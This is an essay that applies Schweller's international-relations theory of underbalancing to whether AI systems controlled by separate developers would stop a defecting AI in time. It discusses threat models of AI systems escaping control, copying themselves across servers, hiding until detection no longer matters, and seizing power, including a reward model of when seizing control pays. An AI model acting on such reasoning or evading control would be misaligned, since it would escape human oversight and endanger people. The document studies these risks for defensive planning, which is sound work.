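# Underbalancing among AI systems controlled by separate developers

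## What underbalancing is and how well history supports the theory

Underbalancing is a term from international relations for a state's failure to respond adequately to a dangerous rival that it needed to help stop. The standard example is Britain and France in the 1930s, which did too little as Germany rearmed and expanded. In his article "Unanswered Threats," the political scientist Randall Schweller (2004) traced such failures to domestic politics. He argued that the states most likely to underbalance are fragmented ones whose leaders face political constraints at home. He tested the argument on cases from the 1860s to the 1930s in a 2006 book, also titled *Unanswered Threats* (Princeton University Press).

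The theory may also be relevant to AI. Several companies now run highly capable AI systems, and each system takes instructions from its own company and that company's customers. If one system escaped human control, people might want the others to help stop it, but nobody knows whether systems that answer to different people, who sometimes disagree, would act together in time. Schweller wrote about states, so it makes sense to ask how well his theory explains them before applying it to AI.

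### Balancing, bandwagoning and buck-passing

A state balances when it builds up its own strength or forms alliances to counter a dangerous power. The political scientists Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), restrict the word to threats that have not yet materialised. By their definition, Belgium and the Netherlands were defending themselves rather than balancing when they fought Nazi Germany, because Germany had already invaded them. Balancing in this sense is a kind of bet, because a state accepts a definite loss now, through spending on arms or concessions to former rivals, to avoid a larger loss that may never come.

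Bandwagoning means joining the stronger or rising side instead of opposing it. Some states do this for protection from the rising power and others for a share of the spoils. A state may also hide, which Savic and Shirkey define as deliberate inaction in response to a threat the state has recognised.

Buck-passing means leaving others to oppose a threat. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, describe it as free riding, in which states stay out to avoid the burden or because they expect to gain while the other powers exhaust one another. They take an example from the theorist Kenneth Waltz. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead.

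Waltz was the central figure in structural realism, a school that explains the behaviour of states mainly by the distribution of power among them. Its core prediction is that threatened states will balance. Schweller thinks they fail to do so far too often for the theory to stand unchanged. Waltz wrote about the tendency of the whole system and allowed that individual states may choose not to balance, so examples of underbalancing do not refute him outright. Schweller set out to explain which states fail to balance and why, which Waltz's theory leaves open.

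### Schweller's definition

R. McKay Stangler's *Review* of the book, in E-International Relations, quotes the definition of underbalancing. A state underbalances if it fails to balance, or balances inefficiently, against "a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor" when its efforts are "essential to deter or defeat it". An episode that lacks any of these three conditions is not underbalancing.

A failure to balance counts as underbalancing only if the aggressor is unappeasable. If concessions would have satisfied the rising power, making them was ordinary diplomacy and may have been good policy. Schweller classifies rising powers by whether their aims are limited or revolutionary and by how much risk they accept, and he recommends responses ranging from engagement to aggressive balancing, depending on the type. He concedes that governments often misclassify them. Leaders who mistake a revolutionary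 power for one with limited aims let it make further gains, while leaders who make the opposite mistake may turn a power with limited aims into an enemy.

A state underbalances only if its own effort is essential. A small country that sits out a contest its larger neighbours can win without it has not underbalanced. Discussions of the book give this condition less attention than the other two, but it matters a good deal when there are many possible defenders.

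Finally, the state must respond inefficiently or not at all. Complete inaction is the extreme case. Schweller thinks states more often react in "paltry and imprudent ways", for example by arming too slowly or signing alliances they do not plan to honour.

He distinguishes underbalancing from overbalancing and nonbalancing. A state overbalances when it mistakes a harmless power for an aggressor and arms against it. It nonbalances when it passes the buck, negotiates or keeps its distance, any of which may be sensible. Nonbalancing can be hard to tell apart from underbalancing. A government that passes the buck to a seemingly capable ally saves itself effort, but if the ally proves too weak to manage alone, the same policy meets the definition of underbalancing. The government may only learn which it was after the fact.

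This leads Stangler to ask whether it isn't easy to diagnose underbalancing in hindsight. Schweller admits that inferring intentions from behaviour is "a very tricky business" but maintains that his framework works in real time. Stangler is not fully persuaded. He notes that Schweller's book clears Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister from 1937, of misperception and naivety, but that a paragraph later Schweller accuses him of hubris for believing that he knew Hitler's intentions.

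### Willingness and ability

Schweller's explanation rests on four features of a state's domestic politics. Two of them mainly affect whether its leaders want to balance.

Elite consensus is agreement among decision-makers that a threat exists, how grave it is and what to do about it. Elite cohesion is the absence of lasting factional splits among the same people. Every minister in a cabinet may agree that a neighbouring country is dangerous, yet the cabinet may still contain factions that worry more about losing office to each other. Schweller expects such factions to quarrel over which foreign threat comes first, whom to choose as an ally and where the money should go. Luke Herrington, who also reviewed the book for E-International Relations, notes that in the worst case Schweller describes, some members of the elite collaborate with the enemy to advance themselves.

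The other two features, government vulnerability and social cohesion, affect whether a state that wants to balance can do so. A vulnerable government lacks legitimacy and administrative reach. It struggles to collect taxes, and if it fears revolution, it may also fear the army it would have to raise. People who feel solidarity with one another will accept sacrifices against an outside enemy, but a society split by class, religion or ethnicity may underreact or, in extreme cases, fall into civil war. Structural realists tend to measure power in people, factories and weapons. Schweller argues that governments have to extract these resources and convert them into military force, and that they differ enormously in how well they can.

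Balancing takes both will and means, so a state can fail to balance for lack of either one. Its leaders may fully agree about a threat but govern a country that will not fund a response, or they may govern a rich and orderly country but be unable to agree that a threat exists. Schweller describes five causal schemes in which different combinations of the four features lead to an inadequate response. In the third, a state has a fragmented society and a vulnerable government, and may be about to fall apart. He applies this scheme to Brazil and Argentina in the 1860s, whose governments were struggling to hold their own countries together.

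This view belongs to neoclassical realism, whose adherents accept that pressure from abroad matters but think domestic politics shapes how a state responds to it. Two states in the same international position can therefore respond quite differently, and Schweller's case studies are meant to show this.

### The cases

Interwar Britain is the most familiar case of underbalancing. Schweller argues that British leaders refused to risk political stability at home for greater security abroad. The First World War had drained the country, and after the Depression voters wanted money for social programmes. A continental alliance would also have exposed domestic policy to the demands of foreign partners. The government did strengthen the Royal Air Force and anti-aircraft defences, which Herrington describes as a half measure against bombing raids. British leaders eventually agreed that Germany was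 a threat but disagreed about how to respond. One faction favoured a more active form of appeasement, while Winston Churchill's faction wanted a grand alliance with France and the Soviet Union. Schweller concludes that agreement about a threat is not enough to make a state balance against it.

France had deeper trouble in the same years, with class and ideological conflict and governments that fell so often that few could carry out a long-term policy. Schweller finds three camps among French leaders. Optimists believed that Hitler was posturing, realists thought that only the threat of war would stop him, and pessimists agreed with the realists about Hitler but were prepared to let him have Eastern Europe if that kept the peace in the West. French policy became a mixture of balancing, buck-passing, bandwagoning and appeasement. Schweller judges that France was "politically incapable of choosing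 sides" and building a dependable set of alliances.

The earlier French case is the best designed because it compares one country with itself over time. Between 1877 and 1898, royalists opposed republicans, clerics opposed anticlericals, and supporters of colonial expansion opposed its critics. Republicans had reason to resist military spending because a stronger army might help the royalists and the Church return to power. France did little to counter Germany as a result. After 1898, the royalists lost their political influence and the state disestablished the Church, so republicans had less reason to oppose a strong army. Enthusiasm for colonies also faded, the economy grew quickly, and France balanced much more effectively. This sequence fits the theory well, but economic growth would have made rearmament easier for a divided country too, and France concluded its military alliance with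 Russia in 1894, when it was supposedly paralysed.

Schweller's last case is the War of the Triple Alliance, which Paraguay fought against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870. Paraguay was small and exceptionally cohesive under its ruler, Francisco Solano López. Brazil and Argentina were large and disunited, and they did little about Paraguay's growing ambitions until it attacked them. Schweller thinks López went to war partly because he still saw Argentina as the divided country of the 1850s and didn't notice that it was becoming more united. His invasion of Argentina prompted the alliance that defeated him. In their reviews, Herrington and Stangler both criticize this chapter. Herrington thinks it should have concentrated on the Brazilian and Argentine response, because Paraguay was expanding and not balancing against anyone. Stangler calls it the weakest part of the book.

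### Weak points in the theory

Evan Resnick reviewed the book in *Perspectives on Politics* and called it a "formidable first cut" on the subject, a phrase that Princeton University Press quotes among its endorsements. The book's own cases show some of the work that remains.

Hindsight can easily influence judgments of how divided a government or society was. Almost every government contains factions, so a historian who knows that a country failed to respond can usually find a split that seems to explain the failure, while one who knows that it succeeded can treat a similar split as normal politics. In interwar Britain, for example, leaders agreed on the threat but disagreed about strategy, and it is hard to tell from the definitions alone whether that is high consensus with low cohesion or moderate consensus.

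Among the states in Schweller's case studies, only France after 1898 balanced effectively before a war began. This is a serious gap for a causal theory, because even if every failure involved division, a reader cannot tell whether division was less common among states that succeeded. The comparison within France helps, but it supplies only one success, with the complications already mentioned.

Cohesion may also be dangerous. Paraguay, the most united state in the book, started a war that ruined it. In his final chapter, Schweller presents the fascist state as the model of successful mobilisation, but the fascist powers provoked coalitions that destroyed them.

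A defender of Schweller could answer that his theory is meant to explain why states do too little, so it need not explain why internally united states do too much. This seems right, but it leaves open how democracies compare with other states. Schweller expects democracies to balance slowly because many people in them hold a veto. Open argument might still help a government recognise a threat correctly, even while it delays the response.

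Schweller does not appear to have answered his reviewers. His own publication list (Schweller 2026) includes no title that looks like a reply, and the closest in subject is a 2009 chapter on state mobilisation and expansionist ideology.

### Uncertainty and the value of waiting

A rival explanation of the 1930s doesn't depend on domestic division. Savic and Shirkey treat balancing as a decision that governments face repeatedly. Even a government inclined to balance has to decide whether to start now or wait for a better moment, without knowing several things that matter to the choice.

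Their formal model gives each unknown a symbol. The challenger's intentions are α, the present balance of power is β, and γ is the amount by which the challenger's latest move would shift that balance if nobody responded. A state's loss from delay is δ, which lies between 0 and 1 in the basic model. Near 0 a state loses little by waiting, and near 1 it does better to act early. They also allow δ to be negative when delay helps, as it may for a state in the middle of modernising its forces, and they think Britain and France believed δ was negative. The last unknown is the smallest coalition that could succeed, as a share of all potential balancers.

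Savic and Shirkey conclude that uncertainty about a rival's strength does more harm than uncertainty about its intentions. If governments know how strong a rival is, they know how large a coalition they need, and they can assemble it and wait to see what the rival does. If they know that the rival is hostile but can't judge its strength, they don't know how many partners would be enough. Each government is then tempted to gamble that the others will manage without it, or to decide that resistance is hopeless. Savic and Shirkey also conclude that states are more tempted to put off a burden than to hand it to another state. They argue that Britain and France mainly put off the burden in the 1930s, whereas Christensen and Snyder explain the period as buck-passing between allies.

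The 1938 crisis over the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia that Hitler demanded, offers them a good deal of evidence. French leaders largely understood what Hitler wanted, but they greatly overestimated his forces, as the figures that Savic and Shirkey collect from earlier historians show.

| German forces, 1938 | French estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Available divisions | 116 | 72 |
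| First-line aircraft | 2,760 | 1,669 |
| Share of those aircraft of modern design | 85% | 50% |
| Aircraft production per month | 1,000 | 450 |

The head of the French air force staff warned that only 27 of his planes were modern. Britain would promise no more than two divisions for France. Each government also tended to compare only its own forces with Germany's, when it should have counted the combined forces of Britain, France and Czechoslovakia. German generals were worried too, because the plan for invading the Sudetenland left ten divisions in the west to face 56 French ones.

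Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, reach a similar view of Britain. They argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat, believed that the balance of power had already shifted towards Germany by 1936, and appeased Hitler to gain time until rearmament could shift it back. If they are right, this challenges both Schweller's account of the motives and his classification of the case. A government that delays because delay is its best available policy has not responded inefficiently, so by Schweller's own definition the most famous case of underbalancing would not count as one.

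The delay had mixed results. Savic and Shirkey note that the overall military gap between Britain and Germany grew between 1938 and 1939, although Britain narrowed it in the air, where British leaders most feared attack. On land, the delay hurt France and Britain, which lost the possible help of Czechoslovakia's army and border fortifications in the coming war.

Still, it would be premature to replace domestic politics with uncertainty as the explanation. Savic and Shirkey deliberately leave domestic politics out of their model, but they say it played a part in the case, and their narrative includes several examples that fit Schweller's theory. Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister in 1936, worried that opposing Germany over the Rhineland would anger working-class voters. In September 1938 three French ministers threatened to resign if their prime minister, Édouard Daladier, kept taking a hard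 line. Strikes held back French industry, and each war scare set off a financial panic that made it harder to borrow for rearmament.

The French government's conviction during the Rhineland crisis that Germany was superior is especially hard to explain by uncertainty alone, because French military intelligence was reasonably accurate and pointed the other way. Two years later Daladier told the British that "the military situation was really determined by the political situation". Leaders who lack the political strength to fight have a motive to believe that they would lose, so political division may have produced some of the uncertainty. Savic and Shirkey call it debatable how far the gloomy comparisons reflected real doubt and how far leaders were looking for reasons not to act.

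Domestic division can delay a state's response to a threat, and it very likely did so in France before 1898. The evidence does not establish how often this happens, or that cohesive states generally balance better than divided ones. Governments with no serious division may also wait too long if they misjudge their enemy's strength or expect their own to grow.

### Division inside an actor and division between actors

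In AI, a developer is the company that trains a model and sets its basic rules. An operator is a business or person that deploys the model and gives it instructions within those rules, as a bank might do with a customer-service assistant. A user is whoever works with the deployed system. These three parties, in that order of authority, form the system's principal hierarchy, the people and organisations whose instructions it follows. An open-weight model complicates this arrangement because its developer has published its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it without the developer's approval.

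A defecting system is an AI system that acts against its principals' control to gain power or resources that they did not give it. Collective opposition is action by several AI systems, with or without their principals, to stop a defecting system. Such action might rest on prior authorisation, in which principals permit a system, before an emergency, to take stated defensive steps once a stated trigger occurs.

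Divided control can mean that one AI system answers to principals who disagree, or that several AI systems answer to different principal hierarchies. Schweller's theory applies only to the first condition, because it is about what happens inside a single state when the people who must decide and pay cannot agree. The AI counterpart is disagreement inside one principal hierarchy, for example between a developer that permits a defensive step and an operator that forbids it.

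When separate actors fail to cooperate, they face an ordinary collective action problem. Everyone benefits if somebody does a burdensome job, but each would prefer that the others do it. Suppose that at least k actors must act to stop a threat, and that each actor gains b if the threat ends and loses c by acting. An actor's choice changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 of the others act, so a purely self-interested actor will act only when the probability of that, multiplied by b, is greater than c. The probability is small, and staying out looks reasonable, both when plenty of others seem likely to act and when too few do. This reasoning doesn't depend on factions or weak governments, so it applies just as well to actors that are perfectly united internally.

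Schweller's condition about essential effort matters here. When a group has more than enough members to stop an aggressor, no single member's effort is essential. All of them can stay out, the aggressor can win, and none of them will have underbalanced in his sense. Schweller offers little on this kind of failure, and Herrington complains that his book treats the number of great powers in the system only superficially. Christensen and Snyder, who address the problem directly, argue that states pass the buck when they believe that defence has the advantage, because each then expects its allies to hold out without help. When states believe that attack has the advantage, they expect an abandoned ally to fall quickly and rush to its side, as in 1914.

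The two kinds of division can worsen each other. A state whose factions disagree is an unreliable ally, and other states that expect it to waver have less reason to commit themselves. But resolving one kind of division doesn't necessarily resolve the other. A developer could settle every disagreement inside its own principal hierarchy and give its AI system clear permission to act against a defecting system, yet the AI system or the developer might still wait for a competitor to act first.

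## The view that separate control would make AI systems respond too late

On this view, people cannot rely on other AI systems to stop one that defects, even if those systems are well behaved and together much stronger than the defector. Each system would need permission to act from the people who control it, and those people would see different evidence and have different things to lose. By the time enough systems had permission, the defector could have copied itself widely, gathered money and computing power, and become too hard to remove.

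Nobody appears to have applied Schweller's theory to AI systems in full, so the version below combines his four variables with writing on rogue AI and on competition among AI systems. The closest statement of this view is a LessWrong forum post, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, which gives a player's account of a crisis exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In the exercise, an AI system openly went rogue, and the players took a few months to unplug AI servers around the world. By then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that they had lost. They had also switched off the AI systems that might have competed with it. The post suggests that defending systems would have to be "smart enough, and unencumbered enough" to match a rogue one.

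An exercise like this shows what its designers and players find plausible. In addition, the delay came from people shutting down machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI systems that wait for permission.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), which argues for designing AI systems to interact with others, addresses a shorter version of this view. The objection is that spreading capability over many agents "multiplies the points of failure" and makes oversight harder. The paper responds that people already have tools for governing many independent actors, such as reputation systems, but grants that decentralisation guarantees nothing by itself. A supporter of the view would accept that response and ask whether such tools will be in place before the first serious defection.

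### Whether principals see the same threat

The first of Schweller's variables is elite consensus. Inside one principal hierarchy, this means that the developer, the operator and sometimes the user agree that another AI system is dangerous and agree on what to do. They may easily disagree. Suppose a bank uses a developer's model to watch its network, and the model detects another company's system copying itself between rented servers. The developer may have heard of similar behaviour elsewhere, but the bank sees only its own logs and may take the activity for an ordinary break-in or a badly configured program.

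*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of disagreement in exercises at the research organisation RAND. Four groups, which included current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was behind it. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The participants considered these responses "mutually incompatible".

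One game week later, the organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The organisers chose that interval, so it is not evidence of how long a real investigation would take. The conflict between the responses is better evidence, because the players raised it themselves in all four runs. But they also found steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Principals who disagree about the attacker can therefore still agree on part of the response.

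Principals would find it harder to agree that a system had defected if it did so gradually than if it attacked openly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, treats loss of control as a matter of degree, from deviations that people can easily contain to permanent catastrophe. If so, there may be no obvious moment when every principal should become alarmed. The paper also notes that developers have more information than regulators. Operators and rival developers would probably have a similar problem, since they might depend for evidence on the company whose system had defected, and that company would have reasons to describe the incident as minor.

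Even clear warnings may not produce action. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) thinks it plausible that all the reasonably cautious actors will one day know that some capable AI systems tend to seek power, and that other people will keep using them anyway. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. Carlsmith admits that harm from AI may be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. The comparison therefore probably overstates how long people would take to respond to an open attack, but it fits a slow accumulation of power much better.

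### Conflicting interests

Elite cohesion concerns whether the principals' interests conflict. An operator loses a service it pays for while the model is used for defence, and may also be a customer of the company whose system has defected. The developer has its reputation to protect, and a user may just want a task finished. These conflicts seem mild compared with the one between royalists and republicans in nineteenth-century France, because few principals would want the defector to win. They would matter most early on, when the threat still looks small compared with the inconvenience of responding.

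Conflict could be more intense if the defector were useful to somebody. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) considers several human groups dealing with an AI system of broadly human ability. Some might want to shut it down, while others might keep it running for economic or strategic advantage. He worries that even a system aligned with humanity in general could receive conflicting instructions or offers from factions that want its loyalty. This is a conjecture, since Saklakov leaves formal analysis of the situation to future work.

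Conflicts between developers, though outside Schweller's theory, would add to the delay. If one company's system misbehaves and the incident stays small, its competitors may gain customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the companies that build the most advanced AI, describes a free-rider problem among them. One catastrophe could destroy public trust in the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, but a company that pays for extra precautions shares the benefit with all its competitors. The paper suggests that holding the industry collectively liable for a catastrophe would make this shared interest explicit. However, the paper covers precautions taken before an accident. During a defection, a developer might have more reason to act, because its own servers could be the next target.

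### What acting would cost a developer

Government vulnerability corresponds to what acting would cost a developer. A developer has money, but it faces other costs:

- **Liability.** A developer may have to pay for the damage if its system disables another company's servers, and entering those servers without permission is a crime in many countries.
- **Revenue.** Computing power that goes to defence cannot serve customers, and some customers may leave if the developer pauses its service.
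- **Antitrust exposure.** Competitors that agree to cut off another company's system may have to defend the agreement in court, because antitrust law restricts joint boycotts.

The size of these costs in a real emergency is uncertain. Courts and regulators might well be lenient afterwards, but a company lawyer who has to advise within hours cannot count on that.

In Schweller's work, the closest parallel to the AI case is a government's fear of its own army. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, discusses a "hunter/killer" AI that would seek out and erase a rogue system, and "digital vermin" that would multiply and compete with it for computing resources. He considers both speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adds that a hunter/killer AI would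 probably need to be as unconstrained as the system it was hunting. A developer fighting a rogue AI this way would have to loosen its control over a powerful system of its own, and might reasonably hesitate.

Gruetzemacher's plan for such emergencies shows how caution causes delay. For accidents, such as AI systems that interact too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a falling stock market. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, he recommends careful escalation, in which increasingly senior officials must authorise increasingly severe steps. A defecting system belongs to the second category, so approval would become harder to get as the situation worsened. He also warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

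The most severe steps in his plan include shutting down power supplies, which could harm billions of people. Preventing a false alarm from triggering these steps is a good reason to require authorisation, even though this causes some of the delay that critics of separate control object to.

### Where the comparison fails

The last of Schweller's variables is social cohesion. Its nearest counterpart is a developer's ability to direct its models and computing power to one purpose. The comparison is weakest here, because copies of one model have no classes or religions to divide them, and a developer doesn't have to persuade them to pay taxes or risk their lives. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that the parts of an AI system share its goals, whereas the employees of a large organisation often pursue their own. Carlsmith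 also thinks that copies of one system may coordinate much better than groups of people. Both are writing about power-seeking systems, but the same advantage would help a developer defend against one.

Wu goes too far in concluding that betrayal inside such a system will never happen. Copies with identical parameters may work against each other if different operators give them different instructions. But that division comes from the people in control, so it belongs under consensus or cohesion among principals.

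A developer's ability to respond is limited mostly by contracts and ownership. It may rent its data centres and have promised most of their capacity to customers. If it has released an open-weight model, it cannot direct the copies that other people run. A determined chief executive could overcome many of these obstacles in hours or days, while a country needs years to rearm. AI developers therefore seem better able to respond than Schweller's states, so the argument that they would respond late has to rest mainly on whether they would be willing to act.

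A principal hierarchy also differs from a divided cabinet because it has an order. A developer can overrule an operator, while the factions in a cabinet may have nobody above them to settle a dispute. The developer's authority helps less if operators are allowed to add restrictions of their own, because a defensive step then needs everyone's consent. How often everyone's consent is needed depends on the limits written into developers' rules.

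Developers are also subject to governments, unlike Britain and France in the 1930s, and a government could in principle order five companies to act on the same day. Players in the RAND exercises doubted that the US government was ready to do this. Smith and colleagues report that the players thought the government had little ability to shut down compromised machines, and that they expected to depend on private companies, some of them abroad.

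### How many defenders a threat requires

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer classified shared tasks by how individual efforts combine. His weakest-link case is an island where each resident builds one stretch of the sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. In his best-shot case, several batteries fire at one incoming missile, and the most effective battery determines the result because a single hit is enough. Many real tasks fall in between and need more than one contributor but not all of them.

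AI defection could take any of these forms. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that notices its AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, in which case one defender is enough. He contrasts this with a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, which many owners might have to search and clean. A single AI system could go from the first situation to the second. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which an escaped system still depends on computers that people can identify. He expects the change to be abrupt, because an incident that has outgrown one data centre has probably spread to many.

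Once a system has spread worldwide, a lone defender has few good options. Vermeer examines three that the United States might use alone: AI tools, a shutdown of the internet, and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space. He judges all of them risky and probably insufficient. He roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations, which other nuclear powers could mistake for an attack. He concludes that countries should plan together beforehand.

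*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* raises a different weakest-link problem, in which an attacker can defeat the whole defence by winning in "any single domain" sufficient for takeover. The defence may not require many defenders, since one AI system might protect every domain with only its own principals' permission. But if a different company protects each domain, a single company that hesitates leaves a gap.

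### An illustration with five systems

A small calculation shows how much depends on the number of defenders. The numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose that five developers each have an AI system that could oppose the defector. Each system acts only if all m of its principals approve, and each principal approves with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that a given system acts is then p = 0.8^m. If the defence needs at least k of n systems, the probability that enough of them act is

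P(at least k act) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j systems from n. With n = 5, k = 4 and one principal per system, for example, this gives 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or about 0.74.

In this calculation m represents possible division inside a principal hierarchy, and k represents the need for separate developers to act together.

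| Systems needed | One approval each | Two approvals each | Three approvals each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 99.4% | 97% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 75% | 52% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 41% | 20% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 11% | 4% |

Whether this view is right therefore depends heavily on how many systems must act. If one is enough, the chance of a response is 97% even when each system needs three approvals. If four are needed, requiring a second approval for each system lowers the chance from 74% to 41%, although each principal is still quite likely to agree.

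The table counts only failures to act. A system that can act alone may also attack a threat that doesn't exist. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this the unilateralist's curse, because the chance of a harmful mistake grows with the number of well-meaning actors who decide separately. Suppose that no system has defected but each principal has a 5% chance of wrongly approving an attack. If each of the five systems needs one approval, the chance that at least one attacks is 23%. If each needs two, the chance is only about 1%. A second approval is therefore well worth requiring when one defender can stop the threat, since it prevents most mistaken attacks and barely weakens the defence. When stopping the threat takes four defenders, the same rule weakens the defence greatly.

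The calculation also assumes that principals ignore what they expect others to do. A purely self-interested developer would also consider how likely its own action is to decide the outcome. With two approvals per system and one defender needed, its action matters only if all four other systems stay out, which has a probability of 0.36⁴, or 1.7%. Acting would be worthwhile only if the benefit were about 60 times what the developer would lose by acting. With four defenders needed, its action matters if exactly three of the others act, which has a probability of 38%, so the benefit need only be 2.6 times the loss.

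Defenders are therefore most tempted to leave the work to others when one defender would be enough, and the 99.4% figure may be too optimistic. In a real takeover attempt, a ratio of 60 is not much of an obstacle, because the developer could lose everything. But a smaller theft of computing power could easily go unanswered.

### Adding time

Suppose now that every system eventually gets approval, after an average of three days. The waiting times are independent and exponentially distributed, so a system still waiting is as likely to get approval in the next hour as it was in the first. With five systems waiting, the first approval takes 3/5 of a day on average. The second takes another 3/4 of a day on average because only four systems are left, and once only one is left, its approval takes three more days on average. Suppose also that the defector doubles its resources every two days.

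| Approval | Average day | Defector's size by that day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1.2 times |
| Third | 2.35 | 2.3 times |
| Fourth | 3.85 | 3.8 times |
| Fifth | 6.85 | 10.7 times |

The slowest of the five approvals causes almost half the total delay. The delay can also be much longer than average. There is about a one in six chance that the fifth approval takes more than ten days, and by day ten the defector has grown 32-fold.

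The calculation can include both refusals and delays. Suppose that two principals must approve each system, as before, so that 36% of systems never act, and that the defence works only if enough systems are ready by day four, when the defector has quadrupled. A system that will get approval has a 74% chance of getting it by then. The deadline only slightly lowers the chance that at least one of the five systems acts, from 99.4% to 96%, but it lowers the chance that at least four act from 41% to 15%.

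The rate of growth is the most doubtful assumption here. A real defector might run out of computers to break into, or grow in jumps. Wu points out that rivals usually need less time to block a bid for domination than the leader needs to complete it, and defenders may be gaining strength as well. Growth hurts the defence most when it increases the number of systems that must act, as it would if the defector spread from one data centre to many.

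A slow defence could also make defection more likely. Saklakov models an AI system that earns a reward r at each step and can either cooperate, with some risk that people will shut it down, or give up C in reward to seize control permanently. If it values each future step at 99% of the one before and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50r and seizing control is worth 99r minus C. Seizing control is therefore the better option for the system if C is below about 49r.

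In Saklakov's model, an attempt to seize control always succeeds, so resistance matters only through its effect on C. A system that expected a scattered and hesitant defence would still have reason to estimate a lower C. Similarly, Paraguay's ruler went to war partly because he thought Argentina was still divided.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The 99.4% figure depends on the principals' judgments being independent, but the principals may read the same reports, run similar tests and use the same security companies. Carlsmith notes that the safety of different AI systems can be correlated even when their makers do not coordinate, and the makers' beliefs about a threat could be correlated too.

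Suppose there is a 30% chance that all principals wrongly see no threat, and that otherwise they decide independently as before. If each system needs two approvals and one defender is enough, the chance of a response falls from 99.4% to 0.7 × 99.4%, or about 70%. Adding more systems cannot raise it above 70%, because none of them would respond when all principals make this mistake.

Part of this fall occurs because each system is now less likely to act, at 45% instead of 64%. If five systems each had a 45% chance of acting but decided independently, the chance that at least one would act would still be 95%. The remaining fall, from 95% to 70%, occurs because the systems all fail together.

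When four systems are needed, shared judgment instead makes a sufficient response more likely. The chance that at least four act is 29% with the shared mistake, compared with 13% for five independent systems that are equally likely to act. Principals who think alike miss some threats together, but when they recognise one, enough of them are more likely to respond.

The 30% could depend on the defector's actions rather than on luck. Carlsmith expects a capable system with long-term aims to behave well for as long as detection would hurt those aims, and a system that hides successfully can mislead every developer at once. Differences between developers then help, because one that runs unusual tests or doubts the common view may notice what the others miss. If the defector is still on a few identifiable servers, that developer may be able to stop it without waiting for the rest to agree.

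## The view that separately controlled AI systems would still stop a defector

On this view, a defecting system would probably fail because it would face so many capable defenders, even without an agreement among them. Its supporters expect AI to strengthen security teams, companies and governments as well as the systems that might attack them. Some also see separate control as an advantage, because a defector that deceives one developer still faces the others.

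Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the success of an AI system's bid for power depends on the opposition it meets as well as on its own ability. A system that attacked in a world of advanced AI would face better tools for detecting and containing it, including other AI systems that people had managed to align. Skill at hacking, for example, would help it only if that skill exceeded the defences of the time. A system could also outperform the best individual workers and still lose to a large organisation with good AI of its own. Other power-seeking systems might also obstruct it, though Carlsmith notes that they might cooperate with it. He still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and above 10% a year later.

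### Joint restraint by AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) proposes that many AI systems should jointly restrain any one that seeks too much control. He borrows the term "reverse dominance hierarchy" from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who used it for groups whose members band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. Boehm thinks weapons helped humans do this, because a weak person with a weapon can defeat a strong one. Hendrycks calls the AI version a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state to which people give up power in return for protection.

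Hendrycks proposes this, but by default he expects something closer to a free-for-all. He wants developers to build the technical means for AI systems with different goals to cooperate. He argues that they should do it early because the internet's designers left security until later, and it is still incomplete.

He also says that joint restraint would be useless if one system were stronger than all the rest combined, less effective if power were very unequal, and catastrophic if the AI systems colluded against people. He adds that robust AI systems may be hard to destroy, in which case nothing would equalize power among them as weapons did among humans.

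The condition about combined strength is harder to meet than it looks because it assumes that all the other systems join in. Suppose a defector holds a share x of all power, and systems holding a fraction f of the remaining power oppose it. If the stronger side wins, the opposition succeeds only when f(1 − x) > x, or x < f/(1 + f). The defector's share must therefore be below a half if all the other systems join, below a third if systems with half of the remaining power join, and below a fifth if systems with a quarter of it join.

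### Laws and compromise

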